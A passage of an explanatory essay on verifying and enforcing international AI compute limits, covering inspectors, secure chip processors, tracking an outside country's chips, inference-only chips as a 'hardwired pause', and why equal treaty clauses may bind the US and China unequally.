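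They thought that verifying many agreements was feasible even at short notice, but that most of the technical methods needed years of research. Inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing technology. Two years later, much of the research still seems to be unfinished. In 2026, the think tank IFP recommended that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification.

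Checks that are good enough in the first year may be too weak by the third, because the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls over time. Suppose B would need 100 days to carry out a forbidden run with all its chips. If inspectors can account for 90% of them, the run would take 1,000 days on the remaining tenth, so B would gain little from cheating soon. Two years later, an equally capable model needs only an eighth of the compute, and the same hidden chips could train it in about four months. Scher and Thiergart also warn that developers are getting better at splitting a training run among many sites, so inspectors may need to watch fairly small data centres.

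Hardware guarantees have the most ambitious aim. A separate secure processor would monitor an AI chip, report on its work and, in some versions, stop it from breaking agreed rules. The two governments would first have to trust the device. In *Part III* of their study of such guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that commercial security designs would probably be inadequate, partly because chipmakers rush their products to market. They also note suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Such suspicions would give China good reason to worry about a processor designed in America.

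One proposal is for A and B each to build a processor to the same specification and put both processors in every device, which would lock if the two disagreed. If either side tried to use a back door in its own processor, the other processor would stop it. This might raise the cost of the security from 5% to 10%. Inspectors would also watch the factories and examine a random sample of the finished devices. Sampling one device in a thousand would give them a 63% chance of including at least one from a batch of 1,000 tampered devices. Sampling five times as many, or one in 200, would raise the chance to over 99%.

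### Watching the outsider

Inspectors have no access to C, so A and B have to estimate from outside how soon it will reach the ceiling. They have four main sources:

- **Supply chains.** A and B know which chips and chipmaking machines their own companies sold to C. They know less about what C makes itself or buys through others.
- **Satellite images.** A large data centre needs big buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, all of which show up from above. The pictures don't show what the computers inside are doing.
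- **Power use.** *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a cluster of about 500,000 Amazon chips, each drawing around 500 watts, that trains and runs Anthropic's models. The chips alone would need about 250 megawatts. Electricity use on that scale is hard to overlook, but Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell from power readings what kind of work chips are doing.
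- **Intelligence.** Spies and intercepted messages may reveal plans and unreleased models. A may be unwilling to show B its evidence for fear of exposing its sources, which is awkward if both have to agree that C has triggered the escalator.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to relying on finding secret data centres. They add that export controls make tracking easier, because when chips are concentrated in a few countries, fewer governments need to cooperate.

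The count can be approximate. If A and B know only that C has between 10% and 14% of the world's compute, their estimate of when C will reach the ceiling varies by about two to four months. Whether C can get more chips changes that date by nine months or more. A and B would therefore learn more by watching C's orders and factories than by refining their estimate of the compute it already has.

### Chips that cannot train new models

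In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers published a proposal that relies less on monitoring what chips do. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run approved existing models but are impractical for training. Older chips would gradually go out of service. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, call this a hardwired pause and think it could last a decade or more.

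They give practical reasons to think it could work. Training a model well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. ASML's chipmaking machines depend on mirrors from a single German company, and each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. According to the English version of the article in Mint, refined rare earths also come from only a few countries. China is one of them, so both sides would have something to withhold.

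Holliday explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the chips would restrict certain operations that training needs and specialise in those that inference needs. Designers could also build an approved model permanently into the circuits, an idea engineers have explored since the 1980s. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) describes recent designs that could make this economical for large modern models, although storing a model this way removes only part of the cost of running it. At present, such a chip soon becomes outdated because better models keep appearing. A pause would solve that problem, but nobody could correct a dangerous flaw in a model built into the circuits.

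The change would be large. The newest specialised chips from Google and Amazon listed in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* handle both training and inference. The three researchers also admit that the pause might fail without a thorough count of existing chips, and that today's leading developers could become privileged monopolists.

Stopping training doesn't stop all progress. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes limits on inference among the powers a government might need, partly because existing models could automate AI research. If models on inference-only chips found much better training methods, the remaining older chips would become more dangerous, and the pause would have to end sooner.

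If only A and B adopted the proposal, it would make the one-sided burden worse. Once they retired their training chips, C would own 12 of the 20 units left in the world, or 60%, and the eight small countries would own the rest. Eichengreen and colleagues avoid this by proposing a global pause. Without C's agreement, A and B would have to cut off C's supply of new training chips and wait for its old ones to wear out. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, C would still have about half after three years.

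### How enforcement by hardware fails differently

AI Futures Project has suggested a rule requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. This would have much the same effect as inference-only chips, but only as long as everyone obeyed it.

If inspectors only check compliance with a rule, B can expel them and start training the same day with all its chips, which leaves A very little time to respond. If B's chips can't run training, or can run it only with permission from both governments, B first has to replace them or defeat their protection, which probably takes long enough for A to react.

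Hardware can fail too, and its failures may be harder to notice. A flaw in a common design could affect every chip at once, and A might keep trusting devices that no longer enforced anything. Aarne and Petrie also worry that if one bloc designed the part that issues operating licences, it might be able to restrict the other's chips beyond what the two had agreed. Even legitimate controls can be too blunt. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) points out that switching off a whole chip also stops harmless work on the same system, and looks for ways to slow the chip by degrees instead.

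The more firmly hardware ties A and B to each other, the less freely they can respond to C. An escalator clause can easily raise a limit that is only a number in a treaty, but if the limit is built into the chips, the two governments have to wait for new chips even after they agree to raise it. A sensible compromise might be secure processors that A and B can adjust together, with enough training chips stored under joint guard to respond to C. However, B would try to seize those stored chips first if it decided to break out of the agreement.

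### Whether equal clauses bind equally

Some American critics doubt that the same limit would bind China as tightly as the United States. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be among the most useful verification methods. But an American engineer who learned of a secret training run could go to a newspaper or a member of Congress, while a Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors would risk prison. The same clause would therefore tend to expose more American violations than Chinese ones.

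China can also doubt American commitments, because presidents can abandon what their predecessors agreed. Donald Trump did this in 2018 when he left the nuclear deal with Iran, although inspectors had found Iran to be complying. The American government also can't simply order private companies to stop training. It would probably need a new law, which companies could challenge in court, whereas the Chinese government could impose a ceiling on its laboratories by directive. Hoxtell reports that American negotiators in the Council of Europe talks wanted the convention to cover only governments' own use of AI, partly because Congress had not decided how to regulate companies.

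The same treaty clause can lead to different obligations, even among friendly countries. The Council of Europe convention requires every party to address risks from private companies but lets each choose how. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies directly, the EU will apply them through its AI law, and Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures".

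A and B could reduce the problem by writing duties that don't depend on each other's courts or newspapers. B's inspectors can count the chips in A's data centres without knowing how A passes its laws, and a secure processor works the same way in both countries. A defence exemption would bring back much of the problem, because a government that can move a project from a company to the army without public debate could use the exemption more freely. The agreement would therefore have to cover military data centres, and the armed forces of both countries would probably resist that more than any other term.
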